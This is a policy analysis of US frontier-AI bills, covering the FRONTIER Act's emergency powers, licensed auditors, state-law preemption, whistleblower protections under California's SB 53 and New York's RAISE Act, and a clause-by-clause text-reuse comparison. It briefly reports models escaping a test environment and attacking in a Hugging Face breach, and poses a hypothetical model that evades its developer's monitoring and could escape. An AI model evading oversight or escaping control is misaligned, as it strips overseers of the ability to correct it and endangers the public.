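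Either federal text would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because its models escaped from their test environment and both texts treat a loss of control as reportable even if nobody is hurt. However, neither text defines loss of control, so a company could still dispute whether an incident qualifies. The loss-of-control wording was already in the June draft, before the breach. After the breach, and because of it, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, asked for additional language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

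The FRONTIER Act would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The states leave those standards to the companies.

Second, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to hold it and rule within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could face up to ten years in prison. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, which critics called authoritarian, also included emergency powers and prison terms, but there is no evidence that the FRONTIER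 Act's drafters used its text.

These orders would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The month before, the Trump administration had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The FRONTIER Act would give a company in that position deadlines, written reasons and a way to go to court. An administration could try to avoid these limits by giving a different reason for its action, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

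The Under Secretary could raise the act's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but could not lower them, which would make the act weaker over time. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### The bill's status

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it. Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was among them.

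As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have voted on H.R. 9925. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Unless Congress attaches the text to a larger bill in its last weeks, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Licensed auditors

Unlike the Illinois audit, the assessment of the largest companies draws on the idea of independent verification organisations, which are private auditors licensed by the government. The government decides what result it wants, and competing auditors work out how to test for it. The nonprofit Fathom has been the idea's main advocate.

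California's SB 813, which Fathom promoted, was the first prominent attempt to write the idea into law. As introduced by a state senator in 2025, the bill offered developers a defence against some lawsuits if a licensed body had certified them. It had become law by September 2026. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would also have created a licensing system, but the version enacted in 2026 only directs a state commission to study one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

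*A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, links the federal draft to Illinois because both require outside audits. But Illinois is an unlikely source for the draft's system of licensing auditors. Illinois does not license auditors, and its legislature passed its bill six days before the draft's date of June 2. The proposals in California and Virginia are a closer match.

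The Illinois audit checks only compliance, a limit that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project had criticised. Under the federal proposals, a licensed auditor would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. The June draft required every large developer to have the same auditor assess both adequacy and compliance. The FRONTIER Act separates the two assessments and requires the one for adequacy only from the largest companies.

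Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommendations, and the auditor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the planned response is enough. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Federal officials can read the full report, whereas Illinois gives its officials only a redacted copy.

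Auditors must apply a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. For example, a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so on a simple reading it would pass if its expected benefits were worth $2 billion. Commerce could write rules that treat extreme losses more cautiously, but the bill does not require that. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating either the benefits or the risk, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

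A negative assessment would not by itself stop a release. The bill requires a company to state what it will do about the auditor's recommendations but does not generally require it to adopt them, although Commerce's rules might. The company would have to publish a summary of the findings within 30 days, which would make a bad report difficult to ignore. If the danger were imminent, the Secretary could use the emergency powers.

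Fathom welcomed the bill because it lets auditors improve their methods without a new law and lets the government revoke the licences of auditors whose work fails. King, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, praised the same flexibility in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* and considers the bill the most promising proposal so far.

Competition among auditors also creates a risk, because the company being assessed would choose its auditor and might prefer a lenient one. The bill forbids conflicts of interest and provides for yearly reports by Congress's investigators on how independent the auditors are. But it also gives auditors almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The early SB 813 would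 have protected developers from some lawsuits, while the federal texts protect auditors. Without this protection, few firms might be willing to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage, but it makes the loss of a licence the main penalty for careless work.

### What federal law would displace

The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced general laws and laws covering models already in use. A document from Trahan's office listed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois among those that the draft would "federalize", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The document also listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labelling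 AI-generated content.

The Future of Privacy Forum warned that many state laws do not separate AI development from use. For example, a company might have to retrain its model to comply with a state law requiring chatbots to protect teenagers. Courts would have had to decide whether such a law regulated the chatbot or the development of the model behind it.

The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by listing three subjects that states may not regulate: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to catastrophic risk, and incident reports to government. The ban on state rules for incident reports also covers lesser safety or security incidents, such as a material failure of a safeguard. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases, and the training data law would probably survive.

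Within those three subjects, however, the ban has no end date. It bars state rules for anyone who builds or trains an AI model, including companies too small for the FRONTIER Act to regulate. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that small, specialised models could prove dangerous. Under the ban, a state could not require the developer of such a model to publish a safety plan.

The ban applies to laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but the bill does not define "new". A state could argue that the word protects laws already in force. A developer could answer that states may not "adopt or enforce" such laws, and that mentioning enforcement would serve little purpose if the ban covered only future laws. Whether the three states could keep enforcing their existing laws might depend on which reading a court preferred.

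The list covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, but it omits stricter measures such as the ban on releasing dangerous models in New York's June 2025 bill and the cap on recursive self-improvement that Newsom's administration proposed in November. This could matter to advocates of stricter rules, because states might keep the power to adopt the strictest measures while losing the power to require a safety report. Companies would surely argue in court that such bans and caps conflicted with the federal system.

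Under both texts, state attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports, and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules unless the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violations. States without a frontier AI law would gain an enforcement power. California and New York could still enforce rules on frontier AI but would no longer decide what those rules require.

### The fight over a federal ceiling

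The two representatives argued that uniform rules would benefit safety and business. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte's promise of "clear rules of the road". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made a similar case in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, and credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving the June draft. The fear of fifty conflicting state laws is a weak argument for this bill, because only three states have frontier AI laws and those are nearly the same. The federal government's greater expertise is a better reason for national rules.

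Most of the safety groups that commented on the June draft welcomed its subject but opposed its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Neither group had sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53. Encode, which sponsored both, had organised open letters against the 2025 moratorium.

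The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) also describes a revolt involving labour unions and consumer advocates. The headline overstates the draft's effect, because the draft preserved general consumer law and rules on AI products already in use. Consumer groups had more reason to worry about preemption of laws that affect both a model's design and its use, and the FRONTIER Act's narrower list addresses much of that concern.

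Industry was also divided over the draft. NetChoice broadly supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and feared that developers would have to share trade secrets. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, by contrast, called outside audits essential, along with frameworks and incident reports, eight days before Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill requires all three and blocks states from regulating the same subjects, an approach close to Lehane's "reverse federalism". The June draft had already included the three elements, so the similarity does not prove that OpenAI shaped the bill.

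The FRONTIER Act does more than copy the California bills, so the groups that drafted those bills have a stronger case for calling it a success. It would apply their basic design nationwide, with larger daily penalties, outside judgment of whether safeguards are adequate, and a power to stop a dangerous model. SB 1047's sponsors had wanted mandatory audits and state guidance on safety, but SB 53 included neither.

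Yet the bill's history also supports Carson. Its 72-hour deadline comes from New York and its compliance audit from Illinois, and each state added its provision after California had passed a weaker law. If Congress had enacted the same permanent ban in the summer of 2025, neither state could have done so, and Obernolte and Trahan would have had less state text to copy.

The largest companies would not need an assessment until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first auditor able to do the work. If the Commerce Department never licensed one, that duty would never begin, but the ban on state audit laws would apply from the day the president signed the bill.

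## Whistleblower protections for AI developer employees

The frontier AI laws mostly rely on developers to describe their own models and report their own incidents. Employees can warn the government about a danger their company has missed or hidden, but without legal protection they may lose their jobs for it.

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers reports of illegal acts. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, for example, protects employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of the law. This leaves a gap, because many dangerous decisions about AI break no law. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that Newsom's expert group gave the example of a company that ignores its own safety policy.

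### The OpenAI exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

William Saunders resigned in February 2024 from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. That September, he told a US Senate hearing that departing employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. They also could not tell anyone they had signed it. Equity is a large part of pay at many AI companies, so employees risked losing money they thought they had already earned. OpenAI had dropped these terms in May 2024, after they became public.

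In June 2024, Saunders and twelve other current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

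Legislators took up the request for anonymous channels, but the California and New York bills protected employees only when they reported to government officials or people inside the company. An employee who gave the same information to a newspaper would have had to rely on other laws for protection.

SB 53 would therefore only partly prevent a repeat of the OpenAI agreements. It bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, but it does not mention agreements against public criticism or threats to cancel equity. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* makes this point about equity but misreads a related clause as stopping whistleblowers from suing over a fall in the company's share price. According to the committee's analysis, the clause excludes falls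 in share prices from the $1 billion damage threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

### From SB 1047's broad clause to SB 53's narrow one

Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The protection would have covered reports about models too small for the rest of the bill to apply. It would also have covered corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

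Developers would have needed an internal channel for anonymous reports, open to contractors' staff as well as their own. They would have had to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and keep the records for seven years. State officials could have published a complaint if they thought this served the public interest, after removing confidential or dangerous details.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025) shows that Wiener added the first version of SB 53's whistleblower protections in February 2025. Legislators narrowed them in September.

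The table compares SB 1047's whistleblower clause with the RAISE Act's clause as introduced, the final section of SB 53, and New York's general whistleblower law. The SB 53 text is from FindLaw, a legal information site, and the description of the New York law draws on *New York significantly expands whistleblower law*, an article from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, March 2025 | SB 53 (in force) | New York's general law |
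|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees and officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees; independent contractors |
| Lawful dangers they may report | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
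| Who may receive the report | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner | Attorney General; the developer | Attorney General; federal authorities; managers; covered colleagues who can investigate | Supervisors; public bodies |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required | Not required | Required of large frontier developers | Not required |
| Remedies | Court orders; civil penalties | Court orders; up to $10,000 for each employee and violation | Court orders; legal fees; burden of proof can shift to the developer | Damages, which may include punitive damages |

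SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people this includes. One kind of critical safety incident is the theft of a model's weights, if it causes injury or the loss of property. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, observes that on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security therefore qualifies. On a narrow reading, only members of the safety team do, or only those who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, so employees may not know whether they are protected before they make a report.

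California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own framework or report a critical safety incident. For example, an OpenAI engineer outside the safety team would be protected if they gave the Attorney General evidence that the company had skipped a risk assessment promised in its framework. SB 53 thus partly solves the problem that the governor's experts identified.

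The whistleblower section also covers more models than the rest of SB 53. At a committee hearing on the final amendments, recorded by the news site CalMatters, Wiener said the protections extend to models below the computing threshold. But the employer must still be a frontier developer, so the section does not protect someone at a company that has never trained or started to train a model above the threshold.

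Employees may not know whether their company qualifies, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

### What a worker can do after retaliation

A covered employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report.

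Suppose a company fires a safety researcher two weeks after the researcher makes a report, and cites poor performance. An email in which a manager complains about the report may be enough for the first step. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have fired the researcher anyway, such as bad reviews from before the report.

The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up when it decides whether an order is fair. The order stays in effect during an appeal. A case can take years, so an early order may be worth more to a dismissed employee than a later award of money.

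SB 53 is less clear about what money an employee can recover. It lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects an employee could recover damages. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so an employee may be able to combine claims, though perhaps only after a dispute over which ones apply.

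The government penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, the same as under California's general law. That is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. SB 53's other rules carry penalties of up to $1 million, so a large developer could owe 100 times as much for filing an incident report late as for retaliating against the employee who revealed the delay. Private lawsuits are probably a greater deterrent than the government penalty.

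### How contractors lost their protection in California

In July 2025, SB 53 still protected outside organisations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. According to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the developer could not use a contract to stop these organisations or their employees from giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. A firm hired to test whether a model could help build a weapon could therefore have reported its findings despite any confidentiality agreement.

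Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in early September. According to the committee's September analysis, this excluded auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Under the same edits, only covered employees were protected when they reported dangers that broke no law. The edits also required a "specific and substantial danger", whereas the July text had required only a catastrophic risk.

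The best available explanation comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do by revealing confidential information. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. The sponsors wanted to protect the public, he said, but also took the companies' concern about trade secrets seriously.

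This explains why a sponsor could accept the change, but not who asked for it. Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

The loss matters because AI companies depend heavily on outside workers. The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that developers use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Some contractors may be able to argue that they count as employees, especially if they work full-time for one company on a long contract. An outside testing firm would find that argument much harder to make.

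### How New York's clause disappeared

The RAISE Act's original clause resembled SB 1047's. The New York State Senate's March 2025 text protected workers who reported a serious danger "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". It also protected those who only threatened to report one, which might have helped an employee who wanted to give the company a last chance to act. The employer would have paid any penalty for retaliation to the worker who suffered it.

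Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described these protections in May, but legislators removed them in the June 9 amendments. When California's Assembly committee compared the two states' bills in September, it still listed protections for employees and contractors in New York's bill because it relied on the June 3 version.

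The most likely reason for the removal is that New York already had a strong general whistleblower law, though neither of the bill's authors appears to have given a reason. The Public Press reports that the state will rely on that law. LegiScan's *NY A05144* (2021) records an Assembly version of the bill that widened the law; legislators later replaced that version with the Senate's. SHRM explains that the widened law covers independent contractors and reports of dangers that break no law. Workers sometimes have to tell their employer first, but there are many exceptions.

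New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 in whom it protects and what they may report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers a significant danger to even one person, while SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS is right that New York missed an opportunity in one respect, because developers there do not have to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

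New York's law does little for most employees of AI developers because whistleblower protections generally depend on which state's law governs the job. Many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI must therefore rely on California's narrower rules.

### Other states and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 has protections similar to California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it too requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Michigan's House Bill 4668 and Utah's House Bill 286, neither of which has become law, also included whistleblower protections.

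The broadest federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced with support from both parties in May 2025. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, prefers it to SB 53. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible AI security vulnerability or violation. Whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a report to qualify.

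Grassley's bill would also cancel agreements that force whistleblowers into arbitration, which replaces a trial and usually keeps the dispute out of public view. SB 53 allows such agreements. This difference could affect whether anyone outside the company learns of the reported danger.

Congress does not appear to have passed Grassley's bill, which will otherwise expire with the current Congress in January 2027.

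The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was much narrower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI laws and given them remedies for retaliation, but would not have required companies to tell employees their rights or provide an anonymous channel. The draft would have created many new federal duties, so employees would have had more violations to report, but it still would not have protected those who reported dangers that broke no law.

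The draft's ban on state laws about AI development might also have weakened California's protections. Section 1102.5 would have stayed in force because it is a general law, but the whistleblower section of SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, so a company could have argued that the ban covered that section. If a court had agreed, California's safety employees would have lost their right to report dangers that break no law.

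The FRONTIER Act does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects it would bar states from regulating, so California's whistleblower section would have a better chance of surviving. But part of that section would lose its purpose, because employees could hardly report violations of SB 53's disclosure rules if those rules no longer applied.

### An engineer and a contractor report the same danger

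Suppose a large frontier developer starts using a new model throughout its own business. A safety engineer finds signs that the model can evade the company's monitoring, and reasonably believes that it could escape and cause $2 billion of damage in a single incident. The company has broken no law, because its framework allows the deployment and it has filed every required document. The engineer tells the state's Attorney General, and the company fires the engineer.

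Before 2026, California's general whistleblower law would not have protected an engineer who was dismissed after warning that a model could evade its developer's control, because the engineer had reported nothing illegal. SB 53 lists this danger, so the engineer would have a good case under it if assessing such risks was part of the job and the expected damage was above the law's threshold. The engineer could ask for a temporary order, and the company might have to prove that it had another reason for the dismissal.

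The RAISE Act's original clause would not have covered an engineer who expected $800 million of damage and no deaths or injuries. New York's general law has no damage or casualty threshold, so an engineer working there could still sue if the danger was substantial and specific. SB 1047 might also have covered this danger, because it required $500 million of damage for some kinds of critical harm.

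Illinois will probably offer protection similar to California's from January 2027. Grassley's bill would probably protect the engineer in both versions of the story. The Great American AI Act draft would not protect the engineer in either, because the company had not violated a federal AI law.

Suppose a self-employed contractor hired to test the model finds the same signs and makes the same report, and the company then ends the contract. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have protected the contractor, and Grassley's bill and New York's general law also cover independent contractors.

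SB 53 would not protect a contractor who made such a report unless a court decided that the contractor was really an employee. The company could also have forbidden the report in a confidentiality agreement, since SB 53 limits such agreements only for employees. Illinois's law would probably treat the contractor the same way, because it also uses California's category of covered employees. The federal draft covered only employees who reported violations, so it would not protect the contractor, who was not an employee and did not report a violation.

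SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees but not outside testers, who may have better evidence than anyone else because companies hire them to find problems that staff have missed. Testers may also have less to lose by speaking up than employees whose savings are in the company's shares.

### Objections from industry

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that existing protections were already strong and that SB 53 needlessly rewrote them for one industry. They cited section 6310 of the California Labor Code, which protects reports of unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

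Neither law protects the same reports as SB 53. A dangerous model mostly threatens people outside the workplace, and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects reports of fraud at publicly traded companies. The groups also acknowledged that California's laws deliberately tie protection to illegal acts, so that everyone knows which reports qualify. Their acknowledgment confirms the gap, although this clarity is a reason to accept it.

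Their stronger objection was that researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. When a company tries something new, one employee may see a "specific and substantial danger" where colleagues see a routine experiment. Such disagreements do happen, but the employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief and does not have to be right. New York applies a similar standard to every industry, which suggests that courts and companies can work with it.

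Wiener exaggerated how new the idea was when he called protection for reports of lawful but unsafe practices "a very bold new step". The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect such reports and cover contractors. California's health care law also covers patients. These precedents also weaken the industry's argument that special rules for one sector are unusual.

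Trade secrets are a more serious concern, since a few pages about how a company trains its models could be very valuable to a competitor. But SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not leaks to competitors or the press. Whistleblower reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing a report with other parts of government. Given these safeguards, the risk of exposure does not seem large enough to justify excluding every contractor. Legislators could, for example, have protected contractors only when they report to the Attorney General.

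### Objections from whistleblower advocates

Several early supporters thought the final version of SB 53 protected too few people. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower definition was "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, said employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger would cause enough damage.

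SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that a serious danger exists, not proof that a disaster will happen. Rosenberg is right that this threshold could discourage people, but overstates what they must prove. The law also protects employees before harm occurs, contrary to the Public Press's claim. They may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition need not have caused any harm yet. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition only helps to decide which employees the law covers.

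The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the threshold for requiring that the deaths or damage come from a single incident, so a model that might kill hundreds of people separately over several months may not count. It also objects that a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An employee who learned that criminals could direct a model to shut down a hospital network might therefore have no protected way to report it, unless the company had also broken the law.

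Luskin objects to another exception, for risks from lawful federal government activity, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health. The exception could also matter for AI, since the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, two months before legislators added the exception.

SB 53 requires large developers to give monthly updates to the person who made a report through the anonymous channel, and to share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in them. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, but the channel also has weaknesses. A developer may run it through its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, and the law doesn't explicitly stop the developer from trying to identify the person. That may be easy if only a small safety team can use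 the channel.

SB 53 lets employees use the reporting channel if they act in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion and is then identified may therefore have no claim under the law if the company punishes them. The law also does not guarantee anonymity to employees who contact the Attorney General.

It is also unclear what officials would do with a report of a danger that breaks no law. The Attorney General enforces laws and has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken one. The Institute for Law & AI also finds no federal authority with established responsibility for catastrophic AI risks. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General grounds to act on many of these reports, because it banned using or releasing unreasonably risky models. SB 53 kept employees' right to warn but left out that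 ban.

### Support for the protections and their use so far

Whistleblower protection was one of the least divisive parts of SB 53. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, which had jurisdiction over that section, passed the bill 12 to 0 in the summer of 2025. Anthropic, which had found SB 1047's protections too broad, wrote a letter praising the "clear whistleblower protections" in SB 53. It wrote the letter after the September edits, so it was endorsing the version that did not cover contractors.

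The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how the protections could bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. California officials said OpenAI did not have to report the breach. The law would still have protected a covered employee who reported it with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger. The models' escape and attack fit the kinds of conduct the law lists, but the employee would also have needed grounds to expect a similar incident to cause harm above the law's threshold.

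The public cannot yet tell how often employees have used SB 53's protections. Reports made inside a company normally stay there, and reports to the Attorney General are confidential. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an anonymized yearly summary of the reports from covered employees.

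## How much wording was reused: two clauses compared across the bills

The definitions of severe harm and reportable incidents show where drafters copied text and where they shared only an idea. California, New York and Illinois use the same words for both definitions, except in how they write numbers and join list items. SB 1047 covered similar disasters in mostly different language.

### Severe harm and incident reports in seven texts

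The first two rows of the table cover Wiener and colleagues' SB 1047, as the legislature passed it in 2024, and the RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate passed it in June 2025. The next three rows cover the three enacted laws: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315. The last two rows cover the federal texts of June and July 2026. SB 1047's deadline comes from Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, and the offices in the second row come from TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

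| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Must come from a single incident | Listed harms | Reporting deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a lightly supervised model; comparable grave harms | 72 hours | Attorney General |
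| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Weapons of mass destruction; crimes by an unsupervised model | 72 hours | Attorney General; homeland security division |
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and certain crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
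| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency; Attorney General |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | SB 53's list, reworded | 15 days | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | SB 53's list, reworded, plus cyber weapons | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

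SB 1047 didn't specify a number for "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many people that meant. It also set no dollar threshold for damage from weapons of mass destruction, so a biological attack that killed nobody but closed a port at a cost of $2 billion would have counted only under the last item, for harms of comparable severity.

Although the later figures look similar, an accident that seriously injured 75 people and damaged little property would meet SB 53's casualty figure but not the one in New York's June bill.

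SB 53 also changed what the term describes. SB 1047 and New York's June bill defined a harm, but SB 53 and every later text in the table define a "foreseeable and material risk" of such a harm.

### Counting shared word sequences

One simple measure of text reuse cuts each passage into overlapping sequences of three words and counts how many appear in both. Dividing that count by the number of different sequences in the two passages together gives a score from 0 to 1, known as the Jaccard similarity:

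similarity = shared ÷ (sequences in A + sequences in B − shared)

Both California bills have a phrase about models that act on their own. The phrase in SB 1047 is "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the one in SB 53 is "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the SB 1047 phrase has eight words and six three-word sequences, and the SB 53 phrase has nine words and seven three-word sequences.

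| Sequence | In SB 1047 | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| acts with limited | Yes | No |
| with limited human | Yes | No |
| limited human oversight | Yes | No |
| conduct with no | No | Yes |
| with no meaningful | No | Yes |
| no meaningful human | No | Yes |
| meaningful human oversight | No | Yes |
| human oversight intervention | Yes | Yes |
| oversight intervention or | Yes | Yes |
| intervention or supervision | Yes | Yes |

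Three of the ten sequences appear in both phrases, so the score is 3 ÷ (6 + 7 − 3) = 0.3, or 30 percent.

The score depends on the length of the sequences, so scores are comparable only if they are calculated with the same length. The same two phrases share 4 of 11 two-word sequences, or 36 percent, but 1 of 8 five-word sequences, or 12.5 percent.

The percentages also depend on how long the passages are. If a legislature copied a 50-word clause in full into a 500-word section, the clause's 48 three-word sequences would be less than 10 percent of the section's 498. Dividing by the number of sequences in the shorter passage is a better way to find this kind of copying. By that method, half of the SB 1047 phrase reappears in SB 53.

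The changed words matter more than the score indicates, because they make SB 53's phrase narrower. A model whose work a person checks once a day has limited human oversight, but a developer could argue that the daily check is meaningful.

### What the score gets wrong

A clause can copy an idea and still score low. The last item in SB 53's list of harms is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". In the Great American AI Act draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the same item is "evading control of such developer or a user of such model". The two phrases score zero because they share no three-word sequence, although they are recognisably the same provision. Much of the difference is drafting style, since the federal text uses "such" where the state laws use "its" or "the".

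New names for defined terms also lower the score. SB 1047 and New York's June bill use the same 16 consecutive words to describe the theft or escape of a model's weights. SB 1047 then refers to "a covered model or covered model derivative" and New York's bill to "a frontier model". This change alone lowers the score to 14 of 22 sequences, or 64 percent, even though the clause is plainly copied.

Stock phrases cause the opposite error. Almost any law on this subject will mention a "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon", which produces four matching sequences whether or not one drafter had read the other's bill. Several of the bills call for developers to give a "short and plain statement" of what happened, a phrase the federal rules for civil lawsuits have used since 1938.

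SB 53's clause on stolen weights shares four sequences with SB 1047's clause, for a score of 11 percent. All four come from the words "of the model weights of a", which a drafter could hardly avoid, so the score is no evidence of copying. A researcher can reduce such false matches by discarding phrases common in unrelated laws, or by looking only for long runs of identical words.

Nor can the score show who copied from whom, which depends on dates and drafting history.

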